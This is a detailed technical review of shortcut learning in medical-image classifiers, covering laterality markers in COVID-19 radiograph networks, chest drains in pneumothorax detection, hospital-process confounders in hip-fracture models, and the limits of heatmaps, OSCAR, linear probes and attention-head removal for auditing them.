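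The CycleGAN made both lungs paler when it turned negative radiographs positive, much as COVID-19 does, and darkened them when it turned positive radiographs negative. It also often added or removed laterality markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the image borders. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that the training images contained real signs of COVID-19 that a network could learn, but also markers and borders that would separate the classes just as well.

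The CycleGAN's changes reflect the data it was trained on rather than the classifier. *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) had shown how closely a CycleGAN can copy the make-up of its target collection. The paper trained CycleGANs to convert brain scans from one type of MRI to another. When the target collection had no tumours, the conversion removed tumours from patients who had them. When it had only tumours, the conversion added them to healthy brains. In the chest radiographs, the target collection was full of COVID-19 cases, so paler lungs would be expected whether or not any classifier had learned to use them.

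The team gave the images altered by the CycleGAN to the classifiers. Measured against the original labels, the AUC fell from 0.991 to 0.14 for Dataset I and from 0.995 to 0.11 for Dataset II, which means the classifiers usually ranked former negatives above former positives. DeGrave told Physics World that the CycleGAN must therefore have changed the features the classifiers used.

That is true, but it doesn't separate the effect of the markers from that of the lungs, because the CycleGAN changed both. A perfect imitation of the other class would reverse the ranking of any classifier with a high internal AUC, even one that used only the lungs. The low scores are therefore evidence that the CycleGAN imitated the other class well.

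A CycleGAN can also make edits that people don't see. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained one to convert aerial photographs into maps and back. Details such as black dots on a white roof vanished from the map, yet reappeared exactly in the reconstructed photograph. The CycleGAN had stored them in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern, and noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 was enough to disrupt the reconstruction. Training also rewards a CycleGAN for radiographs for hiding information, and a classifier might respond to that hidden pattern as well as to a new marker.

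### Swapping markers and moving shoulders

Hand edits avoid these problems because they change one thing at a time. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative radiograph. In another negative radiograph, they copied the collarbone and shoulder area to the top corners. The shoulders usually sat at the upper edge of positive images and slightly lower in negative ones, and the team suspected that the network used shoulders at the upper edge as a sign of a positive image.

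Pasting anything into an image can disturb a network, if only through the seams. As a control the team repeated each edit 1,000 times with random patches of the same size. They report the result as

$$p = \frac{r+1}{n+1}$$

where $n$ is 1,000 and $r$ is the number of random patches that had a larger effect than the edit itself. The last column below works back from the published $p$ to $r$.

The preprint gives the network's output as log odds, $L$. The probability is $1/(1+e^{-L})$, so an $L$ of 0 means 50%, and each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

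| Image and edit | Log odds | Probability of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, marker from the negative image | 10.00 → 4.37 | 99.995% → 98.8% | 0 |
| Negative, marker from the positive image | −13.86 → −0.01 | 0.0001% → 49.8% | 4 |
| Negative, shoulders in the top corners | −11.24 → −4.77 | 0.001% → 0.8% | 4 |
| Another negative, shoulders in the top corners | −8.75 → −3.33 | 0.02% → 3.5% | 6 |
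| Negative, marker not highlighted by the heatmap | −1.78 → −1.77 | 14.4% → 14.6% | about 250 |
| Positive, marker not highlighted by the heatmap | 6.26 → 6.35 | 99.8% → 99.8% | about 900 |

(The preprint's caption gives the first shoulder shift as 6.57, but the two outputs differ by 6.47.)

In the second row, adding a foreign marker raised the network's predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to even odds. Because the lungs in the image were unchanged, this is direct evidence that the network used the marker. The 2018 pneumonia study had no such evidence for its metal token.

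The effect in the first row looks weaker when converted to a probability. The positive image lost 5.63 points, which divides the odds by about 280, but its score had started so high that the network still gave it a 98.8% chance of COVID-19. Something other than the marker kept the score high, possibly pale lungs, the borders, the shoulders or some mixture of them. With a cut-off at 50%, none of the six edits would have changed a diagnosis, though the second very nearly would have.

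Swapping the two markers between the images changed the network's prediction by 5.63 points for one image and 13.85 for the other. If the network added a fixed amount for each style of marker, the two shifts would have been equal and opposite. The marker's effect must therefore depend on the rest of the image or on where the marker was pasted, so no single number describes how much the network relied on markers.

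In the last two rows, swapping markers that the heatmaps had not highlighted had no more effect than swapping a random patch. This supports the heatmaps, at least for identifying which markers the network used. It also means that the network didn't use every marker in the images.

Each of these examples is a single case. The 1,000 in each test is the number of random patches, not patients, so a small $p$ means that the marker mattered more than other patches in that image. It doesn't show how often markers matter across a hospital's patients. The team sorted 100 random radiographs from each dataset by whether the heatmap highlighted a marker, which indicates how common the pattern was, but they didn't swap the markers in all of them. Janizek warned in the Allen School announcement that a system may look fine on a handful of X-rays and its problems may appear only over many, and a handful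 of bad cases is likewise weak evidence of how a system usually performs.

The shoulder edit also copies collarbones into the corners of the radiograph instead of changing the patient's posture, so it creates an image that no patient could produce. The random patches control for the seams but not for how unusual a radiograph with misplaced bones is.

Newer image generators may allow a cleaner test. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that shows how a radiograph might have looked with a different projection, sex or age, while trying to keep everything else about the patient the same. Altering every image in a test set this way could show how often a classifier's prediction changes, instead of providing only a few examples. Xing and colleagues report that their images can expose shortcut learning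 in a classifier.

However, the edits sometimes change more than intended. When the model changed the projection, a separate network classified 99.6% of images as having the new projection, but its label for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) matched the patient's original status in only 72.6%. Some of those mismatches may be the separate network's errors. If the rest are real, a changed prediction could come from altered signs of disease rather than from the projection.

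### How much of the performance came from disease

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that "only a minority" of their networks' performance came from detecting genuine signs of COVID-19. They inferred this by subtraction and did not measure it. About half of the performance disappeared at new hospitals, and they attribute that half to cues that don't carry over. Some of the remaining half must come from cues that do carry over, such as posture, projection and the patient's sex, which leaves less than half for signs of the disease.

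If the subtraction is valid, the conclusion that disease accounts for less than half of the margin over guessing depends little on the second step. With training on Dataset II, 40% of the margin remained, which is already below half. With training on Dataset I, 53% remained, so cues that carry over would have to supply only about 0.014 of the AUC of 0.76 to bring the disease's share below half.

But an AUC can't be divided into separate contributions from each cue. The invented two-cue classifier described earlier had an AUC of 0.998 at the training hospitals and 0.57 where the marker varied at random, so subtraction would attribute about 14% of the margin over chance to the disease cue. Yet the same classifier reached 0.76, or 52% of the margin, when every image had the same marker. An external score can therefore understate what a network has learned about the disease. Infected patients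 with clear lungs would lower that score further.

Cues that carry over between datasets can instead raise the scores, but the preprint's evidence for this is indirect. The team averaged all the images in each collection and found that the difference in posture between positive and negative images was similar in both datasets. The shoulder edits suggest that the networks used this difference. Neither result shows how much posture added to the 0.76 or the 0.70. Projection may even have lowered those scores. AP images were less common in Cohen's collection than in the NIH's, but about twelve times as common in BIMCV as in PadChest, so a network that learned to associate one projection with COVID-19 would have been misled by it in the other dataset.

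Researchers could measure this more directly by giving every test image the same marker, borders and posture, then recomputing the AUC. The new AUC would reflect the disease and any cues they had failed to equalise. The audit's few edited images show that such a test is possible, but they can't replace it.

The claim that most of the performance came from shortcuts is therefore probably true but unproven. The Allen School went further in its announcement, writing that the models ignored clinically significant indicators in favour of text markers and patient positioning. The preprint doesn't support that, because its heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs and the positive radiograph with the wrong marker still scored above 98%.

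## Cues that hold across hospitals

A test at a new hospital exposes a shortcut only if the cue stops working there. Laterality markers often stop working because their style differs between hospitals. Other cues persist because most hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed and put tubes into patients they are treating. A network that relies on these cues can score well at a hospital it wasn't trained on without detecting the disease. DeGrave and colleagues warn that an external test alone may not reveal that a model relies on shortcuts.

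### Posture, sex and age

A cue carries over to a new hospital if the network can still detect it there and it still correlates with the disease in the same direction.

DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each of their two datasets to identify the projection and the patient's sex, then tested them on the other dataset. One of the four external AUCs was 0.949, and the other three were at least 0.98. The team's COVID-19 networks had AUCs of only 0.76 and 0.70 when tested the same way.

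The direction of the association between AP projection and a positive label was less dependable. AP images were far more common among the positive images in Dataset II, but rarer in Cohen's collection than in the NIH's. A rule that called every AP image positive would therefore have an AUC of 0.77 in Dataset II but only about 0.43 for identifying Cohen's images in Dataset I. However, published cases like Cohen's aren't a normal mix of patients, and the direction would probably be more consistent between two ordinary hospitals. The team also left out all AP radiographs of patients lying down, for whom projection may be the strongest indicator of how ill they are.

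Patient sex may also be a weak cue, even though it is easy to recognise. If 60% of infected patients and 50% of uninfected ones were men, a rule based only on sex would have an AUC of 0.55.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, tested what else a network can tell from a chest radiograph. They used images of 1,296 hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, along with the public collections MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. These are some of the AUCs:

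| Attribute | Respiratory failure patients | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Aged 63 or over (60 in MIMIC-CXR) | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 0.91 | | |
| Pacemaker | 0.97 | | |
| Medicaid insurance | | 0.70 | |

The team suspected that the networks recognised sex partly from breast tissue, age from bone density and body mass index from visible fat. Insurance doesn't appear on an X-ray, but age alone predicted it with an AUC of 0.70, so the network may have predicted insurance by estimating age. All these tests were internal, but bones and body fat look much the same at any hospital.

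Jabbour and colleagues then tested whether networks use such attributes to make a diagnosis. They built training sets in which one attribute, such as sex, matched the diagnosis perfectly, and tested the networks on patients in whom the two were unrelated. With sex as the attribute, the AUC for heart failure was 0.66, compared with 0.81 for a network trained on data without the link. For pneumonia it was 0.53 instead of 0.78 in MIMIC-CXR, and 0.63 instead of 0.82 in CheXpert. Real links are weaker, but the networks clearly used the attribute when it was available. The networks would have appeared to work if sex had also predicted the diagnosis in the test set.

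### The chest drain

The best-measured cue of this kind is the chest drain, which treats a pneumothorax by letting out the air trapped around the collapsed lung. A drain on a radiograph therefore usually means that a clinician has already diagnosed a pneumothorax.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) discovered the problem by examining the mistakes of a copy of CheXNet that Zech had trained on the NIH collection. A radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain, then labelled the drains in the test set so that the team could score the two groups separately. The AUC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The network therefore did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, since an untreated pneumothorax can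 be fatal, while a treated one is usually harmless.

The overall AUC of 0.87 hid this difference. If both groups are compared with the same disease-free images, the overall AUC is an average of the two scores:

$$\text{AUC} = 0.94\,q + 0.77\,(1-q)$$

Here $q$ is the share of pneumothoraces with a drain. The team put $q$ at 80%, which would give an overall AUC of 0.91, so the published figures are not exactly consistent. The overall AUC rises with the share of pneumothorax patients who have already been treated. In a clinic that used the network only for new cases, $q$ would be 0 and the AUC would be 0.77.

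The networks that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues trained on CheXpert showed the same pattern. Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images raised their scores but narrowed the gap between patients with and without drains by only about 0.02.

A network could also pass one of their external tests by detecting the chest drain. The AUC was 0.810 on CheXpert, where half of the pneumothorax images contained drains, and 0.811 on NIH images when all of the pneumothorax images did. A team that collected only treated patients for its external test would have found no generalization gap, even though the AUC for untreated patients at that hospital was 0.655.

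Other groups have found the same weakness in CheXNet. In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, CheXNet did poorly on pneumothoraces without tubes and notably better as the share with tubes rose. Most teams can't easily check for this because, as *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* notes, the labels in public datasets are too limited for such a detailed comparison. One solution is to leave treated patients out of the test. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* used CT scans to confirm 136 pneumothoraces, then excluded 22 that had received a drain between the scan and the radiograph.

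### Why the measured gaps differ

*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, August 2026) reported a much smaller gap between images with and without drains. MedCLIP is a network trained on radiographs and medical text. The team left its image encoder unchanged and trained linear probes on activations from the final and earlier layers to detect pneumothorax in NIH images. The final-layer probe had an AUC of 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for those without.

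This doesn't necessarily mean that MedCLIP depends less on drains. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested MedCLIP and five similar networks without further training, by comparing each image with short phrases such as the name of the disease. Five of the six, including MedCLIP, did better on images with drains. The differences ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a score based on precision and sensitivity, so they aren't directly comparable with gaps in AUC.

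The size of an AUC gap depends heavily on which disease-free patients the researchers choose for comparison. An invented example makes this clear. Suppose the signs of disease raise a network's average score by 1 standard deviation, and a drain raises it by another 1.5. With the formula used earlier for two varying cues, this single network produces the following AUCs:

| Patient with pneumothorax | Patient without pneumothorax | AUC |
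|---|---|---|
| Drain | No drain | 0.96 |
| No drain | No drain | 0.76 |
| Drain | Drain | 0.76 |
| No drain | Drain | 0.36 |

If none of the disease-free patients has a drain, the gap is 0.20. If researchers compare only patients with the same drain status, the gap disappears, although the network relies on drains just as much. If they compare the first row with the last, the gap is 0.60.

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues used disease-free images without drains. Judging by how they divided their test set, Pedersen and colleagues seem to have compared drained patients only with other drained patients, which would make a small gap likely whichever cues the probe used. Their overall AUC of 0.839 doesn't show whether the probe relied on drains. It implies that the probe correctly ranked about 85% of the pairs in which only one patient had a drain, but this average combines pairs in which the drain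 would help with pairs in which it would mislead.

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, chose the most revealing comparison. They selected CheXpert training images so that three quarters of the patients with pneumothorax had a drain and three quarters of the others didn't. These are the main AUCs from the studies:

| Study and network | Disease-free images | Pneumothorax with drain | Pneumothorax without drain |
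|---|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, CheXNet copy | apparently the same for both | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, tested on CheXpert | no drains | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, tested on NIH images | no drains | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Pedersen and colleagues, probe on MedCLIP | apparently drains in the first test, none in the second | 0.840 | 0.812 |
| Kina and Petersen, fully trained network | no drains in the first test, drains in the second | 0.995 | 0.226 |
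| Kina and Petersen, unchanged MedImageInsight encoder | no drains in the first test, drains in the second | 0.898 | 0.642 |

The 0.226 is strong evidence that the network used the drain, or something that usually comes with it. Larger collapses among drained patients might explain the gaps in the other studies, but they would not explain why a network would usually rank a patient with an untreated pneumothorax below one who has a drain and no pneumothorax. The exact figure is less certain, because the test sets had only 100 images. Kina and Petersen also labelled the drains with software and kept only the images it labelled with high confidence, which may have favoured drains that were easy to see.

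Reliance on drains also depends on how a network is trained. Training the full network can adjust every layer to detect drains, whereas training a classifier on top of an unchanged encoder can only reweight existing features. This may explain the smaller gap with MedImageInsight, and may also have narrowed the gap for MedCLIP.

The drain labels for MedCLIP's test are another problem. For patients with pneumothorax, they came from *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023), which found that its non-expert labels agreed moderately to almost perfectly with experts' labels. For everyone else, they came from software, which reported a drain in 10,494 of 22,931 images (46%). That seems far too many for patients without a pneumothorax. The software also missed drains in three of the five images that Pedersen and colleagues inspected.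 If many of these labels are wrong, the two groups of disease-free images were more alike than intended, and the small gap is somewhat better evidence that the probe relied little on drains.

### Hip fractures and the route through the hospital

Besides visible objects such as drains, radiographs can contain traces of a patient's whole route through a hospital. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, studied this with 23,602 hip radiographs from Mount Sinai, about 3% of which showed a fracture. From the images, their models could predict fracture (AUC 0.78), the scanner model (AUC 1.00) and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUC 0.79).

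To find out where the 0.78 came from, the team paired each of the 207 fracture images in the test set with a fracture-free image from a similar patient. They repeated this with longer and longer lists of characteristics to match:

| Characteristics matched | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| None (random fracture-free images) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall | 0.67 |
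| All of these plus scanner, department, order priority and other details of care | 0.52 |

After full matching, the model did no better than guessing (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Matching by age and sex alone would not have revealed the problem.

A second model, given only the details of care, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the image model. Adding the image to those details brought no improvement. Developers could use an image-free model like this as a baseline, much as Maguolo and Nanni proposed for source recognition.

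A model that can detect fractures should still distinguish the matched patients, even though the matching made this harder. An urgent order partly reflects a doctor's suspicion of a fracture, so the matched patients without fractures were people who looked as if they might have one. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on an Australian hip-fracture network built by Gale and colleagues, and its AUC stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer characteristics to match.

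The difference probably comes from how the teams built their models. Gale and colleagues had about twice as many training images and a higher share of fractures. They also cropped each radiograph to the hip joint and kept it at high resolution. The Mount Sinai model used features from a network trained on everyday photographs and condensed each image to 10 numbers. This summary was enough to identify the scanner but perhaps too crude to capture a fracture line. The Mount Sinai study shows that context can account for nearly all of a model's apparent skill, but its model was too simple to show how often that happens.

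### Is context legitimate evidence?

Badgeley and colleagues note that clinicians interpret images better when they know the patient's circumstances. They argue that a fully autonomous system can also benefit from information about patients and their care, whether or not anyone knows the system is using it. Jabbour and colleagues accept that a link that holds across populations, such as older people's higher risk of pneumonia, may be worth learning. Under Bellamy and colleagues' definition, such a cue wouldn't count as a shortcut, because it works wherever the model will be used.

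The objection is that hospital staff already have this information. They know which patients are confined to bed, and whoever inserted a chest drain knows about the pneumothorax. A prediction based on these facts adds nothing and may lead a doctor to count them twice.

For example, suppose the odds of pneumonia are 1 to 16 across a hospital but four times as high, or 1 to 4, among patients imaged in bed. A doctor who knows that a patient was imaged in bed should start from a probability of 20%. If a model has learned only to recognise bedside images, its output for this patient will indicate a fourfold increase in the odds of pneumonia. A doctor who treats that output as new evidence will raise the odds to 1 to 1 and the probability to 50%, even though the output adds no information about the patient's lungs.

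Badgeley and colleagues simulated such a doctor with a formula that treats the image score and the patient's details as independent evidence. The combination had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together. Double counting therefore did little harm to the ranking of patients, but AUC doesn't measure whether the probabilities are right, and the example above gets the probability wrong. The patient's details alone had an AUC of 0.79, so the image score still helped. It may have reflected aspects of care that those details left out.

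Which argument applies depends on the model's purpose. Researchers searching an archive for old cases of pneumothorax only want to know who had the condition, so even a drain is fair evidence. Age and posture can also reasonably inform a system that decides by itself which patients need another test, as long as the hospital's practices stay the same. Posture would no longer help if the hospital began imaging everyone in bed.

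The objection is stronger when a radiologist uses the model as a second opinion, because they need to know what the image adds. Badgeley and colleagues suggest giving the model the patient's details as explicit inputs and reporting their contribution separately from the image's. A doctor could then adjust for something missing from those inputs, such as a treatment that lowers the patient's risk.

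Contextual cues are most harmful when a classifier is meant to find disease that staff have missed. If a hospital used pneumothorax scores to decide which X-rays a radiologist should read first, a network that relies on chest drains would move treated patients ahead of untreated ones. Similarly, a patient with early pneumonia may still be well enough to stand for a PA image, and a network that associates pneumonia with bedside images would lower that patient's score.

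## What heatmaps and internal probes can and cannot show

Researchers could measure how much pneumothorax networks gained from chest drains because a radiologist had noticed the drains and labelled them. Often nobody knows which cue a network uses, so an auditor has to look for it in the network's mistakes, heatmaps or internal activations. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues point out that searching through mistakes is subjective, because the auditor has to see what the misclassified images have in common. Software can group the images automatically, but a person still has to review the groups, and a group forms only if the cue clearly separates the images in the network's features.

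### What a glow over the lungs means

A heatmap shows which pixels contributed to a prediction, but not which property of those pixels mattered. If it highlights the lungs, the network may have used opacities, the grain in a particular scanner's images, or the exposure.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a network's output is simply the average brightness of the image times a constant $k$. With $N$ pixels, the gradient is $k/N$ at every pixel, so Expected Gradients, the heatmap method in the COVID-19 audit, gives pixel $i$ the importance

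$$\phi_i = \frac{k}{N}\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the average value of that pixel in the reference images. The heatmap is then just a picture of how this radiograph differs from the average one. If the lungs are 0.3 paler than average and everything else is 0.05 paler, the lungs glow six times as strongly as the rest. The network seems to be examining the lungs, yet its output would be the same if all the extra brightness were in the corners.

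A heatmap has no particular region to highlight when a classifier relies on a faint pattern spread evenly over the image. If all 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image contribute equally, each accounts for about 0.002% of the output. Such cues are a realistic worry, since Zech and colleagues could identify the hospital from most regions of a radiograph.

### Tests with a planted cue

To test heatmaps properly, researchers need networks whose shortcut they already know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues made such networks by planting a cue in the training images (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). They used hand radiographs (to estimate bone age), knee radiographs and dog photographs, but no chest radiographs. In one version, they pasted a hospital tag reading "MGH" onto every hand image from the pre-puberty group. In others, they added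 a striped pattern or blurred the background.

They then checked whether the networks used the cue. They took untagged images that a network had not placed in the pre-puberty group, added the tag, and counted how many moved to that group. They called a network biased if more than 85% moved, and clean if fewer than 10% moved for every cue and group they tried.

Next, they compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity on which identical pictures score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the averages for the tag on hand radiographs:

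| Heatmaps compared | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased network on tagged images, against an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean network on tagged images, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Biased network against clean network, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

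(SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation keeps only the positive part of the signal as it passes back through the network.)

The top row shows that all four methods highlighted the tag when the network used it. But they also tended to highlight the tag when the network did not use it, probably because gradients tend to pick out edges and a tag's edges are sharp and high-contrast. With the plain gradient, the difference between the two cases was only 0.09. A highlighted marker on a chest radiograph is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the marker, but a good reason to test whether it does, as DeGrave and colleagues did by swapping markers between images.

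The bottom row represents an auditor who has no images with the cue, or doesn't know which images have it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps would not alert this auditor. That seems right in practice, although the figures are less clear. By their scale, 0.35 to 0.39 is weak similarity, so the maps from the biased and clean networks did differ. But two clean networks from separate training runs might also differ, and an auditor with a single network has nothing to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may detect unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing types of explanation on that task.

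A network's reliance on the blurred background was harder to detect than its reliance on the tag or the stripes. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed it, even when the researchers looked for it specifically. Of the three planted cues, blur most resembles a difference in scanner noise or image processing.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which requires the user to choose a concept, such as a hospital tag, and collect images that contain it. TCAV finds the direction in the network's activations that separates these images from others, then measures whether a small step in that direction raises the score for a class. It revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but only when the user had chosen the right concept. Even then, it had difficulty detecting reliance on the blur.

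Finally, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants got a warning about possible shortcuts and some didn't. These are the median ratings for the biased network:

| What participants saw | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
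| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but only those who had both a warning and TCAV scores leaned towards rejecting the network. Radiologists might do better with chest radiographs than this group did with dogs, since they know what a lung should look like, but they would still have trouble with a cue that people can't see.

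### Comparing heatmaps from three networks

An auditor can compare many heatmaps statistically instead of inspecting them one at a time. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called OSCAR in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. In their chest radiograph experiment, the diagnosis was pleural effusion and the suspected shortcut was the patient's sex. They selected front-to-back CheXpert images for training so that 4,975 women had an effusion and 25 did not, with the numbers reversed for men.

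OSCAR then works as follows:

1. Train two more networks besides the one under audit. One learns the diagnosis from a balanced set, with 2,500 images for each combination of sex and diagnosis. The other learns to identify the patient's sex.
2. Make a heatmap for every test image with each of the three networks. By default, OSCAR uses Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layers by how strongly they raise the score.
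3. Divide each heatmap into regions, average the heat in each region, and rank the regions from most to least important.
4. Take each region's median rank over all the test images. This gives one profile per network: $R_T$ for the network under audit, $R_S$ for the sex network and $R_B$ for the balanced one.
5. Use $R_B$ to predict $R_T$ and $R_S$ by linear regression, and keep the residuals $e_T$ and $e_S$, which are the parts that the balanced network's profile doesn't explain.
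6. Calculate the correlation between $e_T$ and $e_S$, known as a partial correlation.

A high partial correlation means that the network under audit departs from the balanced network in the same regions as the sex network does. OSCAR also maps how much each region contributes, by standardising the residuals and multiplying them:

$$\text{contribution of region } r = z_{T,r}\, z_{S,r}$$

The product is positive when a region is either more important than expected to both networks or less important than expected to both. A bright region on this map may therefore be one that neither network relies on much.

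The partial correlation was between 0.90 and 0.92 for one network design and between 0.76 and 0.80 for another. It fell towards zero as the team added more women without an effusion and more men with one, so it tracked the strength of the planted link. The p-values are less convincing because OSCAR calculates them by shuffling the regions as if they were independent. Grad-CAM maps are coarse (about 7 by 7 for the ResNet-50 network used here), so neighbouring regions share much of their heat.

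On chest radiographs, OSCAR didn't find a particular place where the shortcut was. The contributions were spread over much of the image, and Achara and colleagues suggest that the shadow of breast tissue may be part of the cue. They also used the maps to turn down the regions associated with sex inside the finished network. The table shows the effect on worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy in whichever combination of sex and label the network handles worst. It includes face photographs, for which the label was hair colour and the shortcut was again sex:

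| Task and network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chest radiographs, ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 30.3% |
| Chest radiographs, InceptionV3 | 34.6% | 33.4% |
| Face photographs, ResNet-50 | 20.8% | 74.8% |
| Face photographs, InceptionV3 | 17.2% | 38.0% |

Turning down regions helped greatly with faces, where the cue was mostly in the lower face, but made almost no difference on the radiographs. This may be partly because effusions also vary in position, so no fixed set of regions contains the disease.

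OSCAR doesn't need anyone to mark the shortcut in the images, but the auditor must suspect an attribute and have labels for it. OSCAR also needs a balanced network, which can't be built from a completely confounded COVID-19 training set.

### Reading a network layer by layer

Linear probes bypass the image and examine the network's activations directly. A researcher passes images through the network without changing it, records the activations $h$ at one layer, and trains a simple classifier on them:

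$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ change during training. If the probe can predict the patient's sex on new images, the layer encodes sex, but the network may not use it.

Achara and colleagues trained probes to predict sex from the biased effusion network and from the balanced one. With ResNet-50, the probe's AUC was 0.924 for the biased network and 0.909 for the balanced one, so both encoded sex almost equally well. Yet the biased network classified only about 26% of its worst group correctly, and the balanced network did substantially better on the same test patients. An auditor with only the probe results would have seen little difference between the two networks. With InceptionV3, the AUC was lower for the balanced network (0.758, compared with 0.877 for the biased one) but still far above chance.

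Probes at several depths can show where in a network a cue becomes readable. According to Pedersen and colleagues, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh trained convolutional networks on images with planted cues and attached probes to the intermediate layers. Noise spread over the whole image showed up in the early layers, and a red square in the later ones. This makes sense because early layers respond to fine texture. The probes also average each feature over the whole image, which dilutes a small mark until a deeper layer has a feature that responds strongly to it.

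Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same pattern with real cues, using 17 probes on the image encoder of MedCLIP. At each depth they measured the probe's confidence, defined as the distance of its output from 0.5. For pneumothorax in NIH images, confidence stayed low through the first 13 of the 16 blocks, then rose. Among images without pneumothorax, final confidence was higher for those labelled as having a drain. A drain is a local object, so a late rise fits the results with the red square. But pneumothorax is also a local sign and could produce a late rise itself. The drain labels for images without pneumothorax were also unreliable.

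For pneumothorax in PadChest, confidence jumped at the third block. The team had compared images from Philips and Imaging Dynamics scanners, and scanner noise should produce an early jump if it were the cue. But the Imaging Dynamics images also had an "R" marker in the corner, and the team could not tell whether the probes responded to the noise or the marker.

Confidence is also hard to interpret here because only 0.4% of the PadChest images showed a pneumothorax. A probe that had learned only this rate would output 0.004 for every image, which is a confidence of 0.496 out of a possible 0.5.

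The AUCs from the final probe are more informative about the scanner. For pneumothorax, the AUC was 0.801 on Philips images and 0.852 on Imaging Dynamics images, but 0.875 on all of them together. Zech and colleagues also found a pooled score higher than both separate scores when they combined two hospitals. In the PadChest test set, 78 of the 82 images with pneumothorax came from Philips machines, while the images without it were split about evenly. To reach 0.875, the probe must have scored the Philips image higher in 94% to 99% of the pairs made up of a Philips image with pneumothorax and an Imaging Dynamics image without it. Enlarged hearts were about equally common on both machines, and their pooled AUC of 0.905 lies between the separate AUCs of 0.893 and 0.917.

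The pneumothorax probe probably relied partly on recognising the scanner, or on differences between the patients imaged on each machine. The evidence is only suggestive, because there were just four positive Imaging Dynamics images. It also applies only to the probe, which the team trained on PadChest. MedCLIP itself may never use that information.

### Removing attention heads

Removing the part of a network that responds to a cue might show whether the cue matters, if researchers can find that part. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) tried this in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*. A vision transformer divides an image into small patches, and its attention heads determine how much information to take from each patch. The network they studied had 144 heads. On the first radiograph they examined, one head placed 34.6% of its attention on a single corner patch that contained text.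 An even spread would give each patch about 0.5%.

The team then ran 200 images from Cohen's web collection through the network. In 123 of them, the head's attention to the top left corner was more than twice its attention to the centre of the image, where the lungs are. To test whether the text in the corner caused this, they painted over the corner with texture from the surrounding area. Attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the centre rose by an average of 52% in the 123 images and hardly changed in the other 77.

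This shows that the head responds to something in the corner, most likely the text. Calling it an annotation reader slightly overstates the finding, because the network was trained on everyday photographs, which would not have taught it what the text on a radiograph means. The head may respond to any small, high-contrast object near the edge.

Removing the head changed few diagnoses. When the team deleted it from a similar network that others had fine-tuned on CheXpert, 10 of the 200 predictions changed. The rate was 4.9% among images where the head's attention to the corner was high and 5.2% among the others. In a second classifier, trained to detect pneumonia, only one prediction changed. Deleting three suspect heads together from the CheXpert classifier changed about 10% of predictions, again no more often in images with high corner attention.

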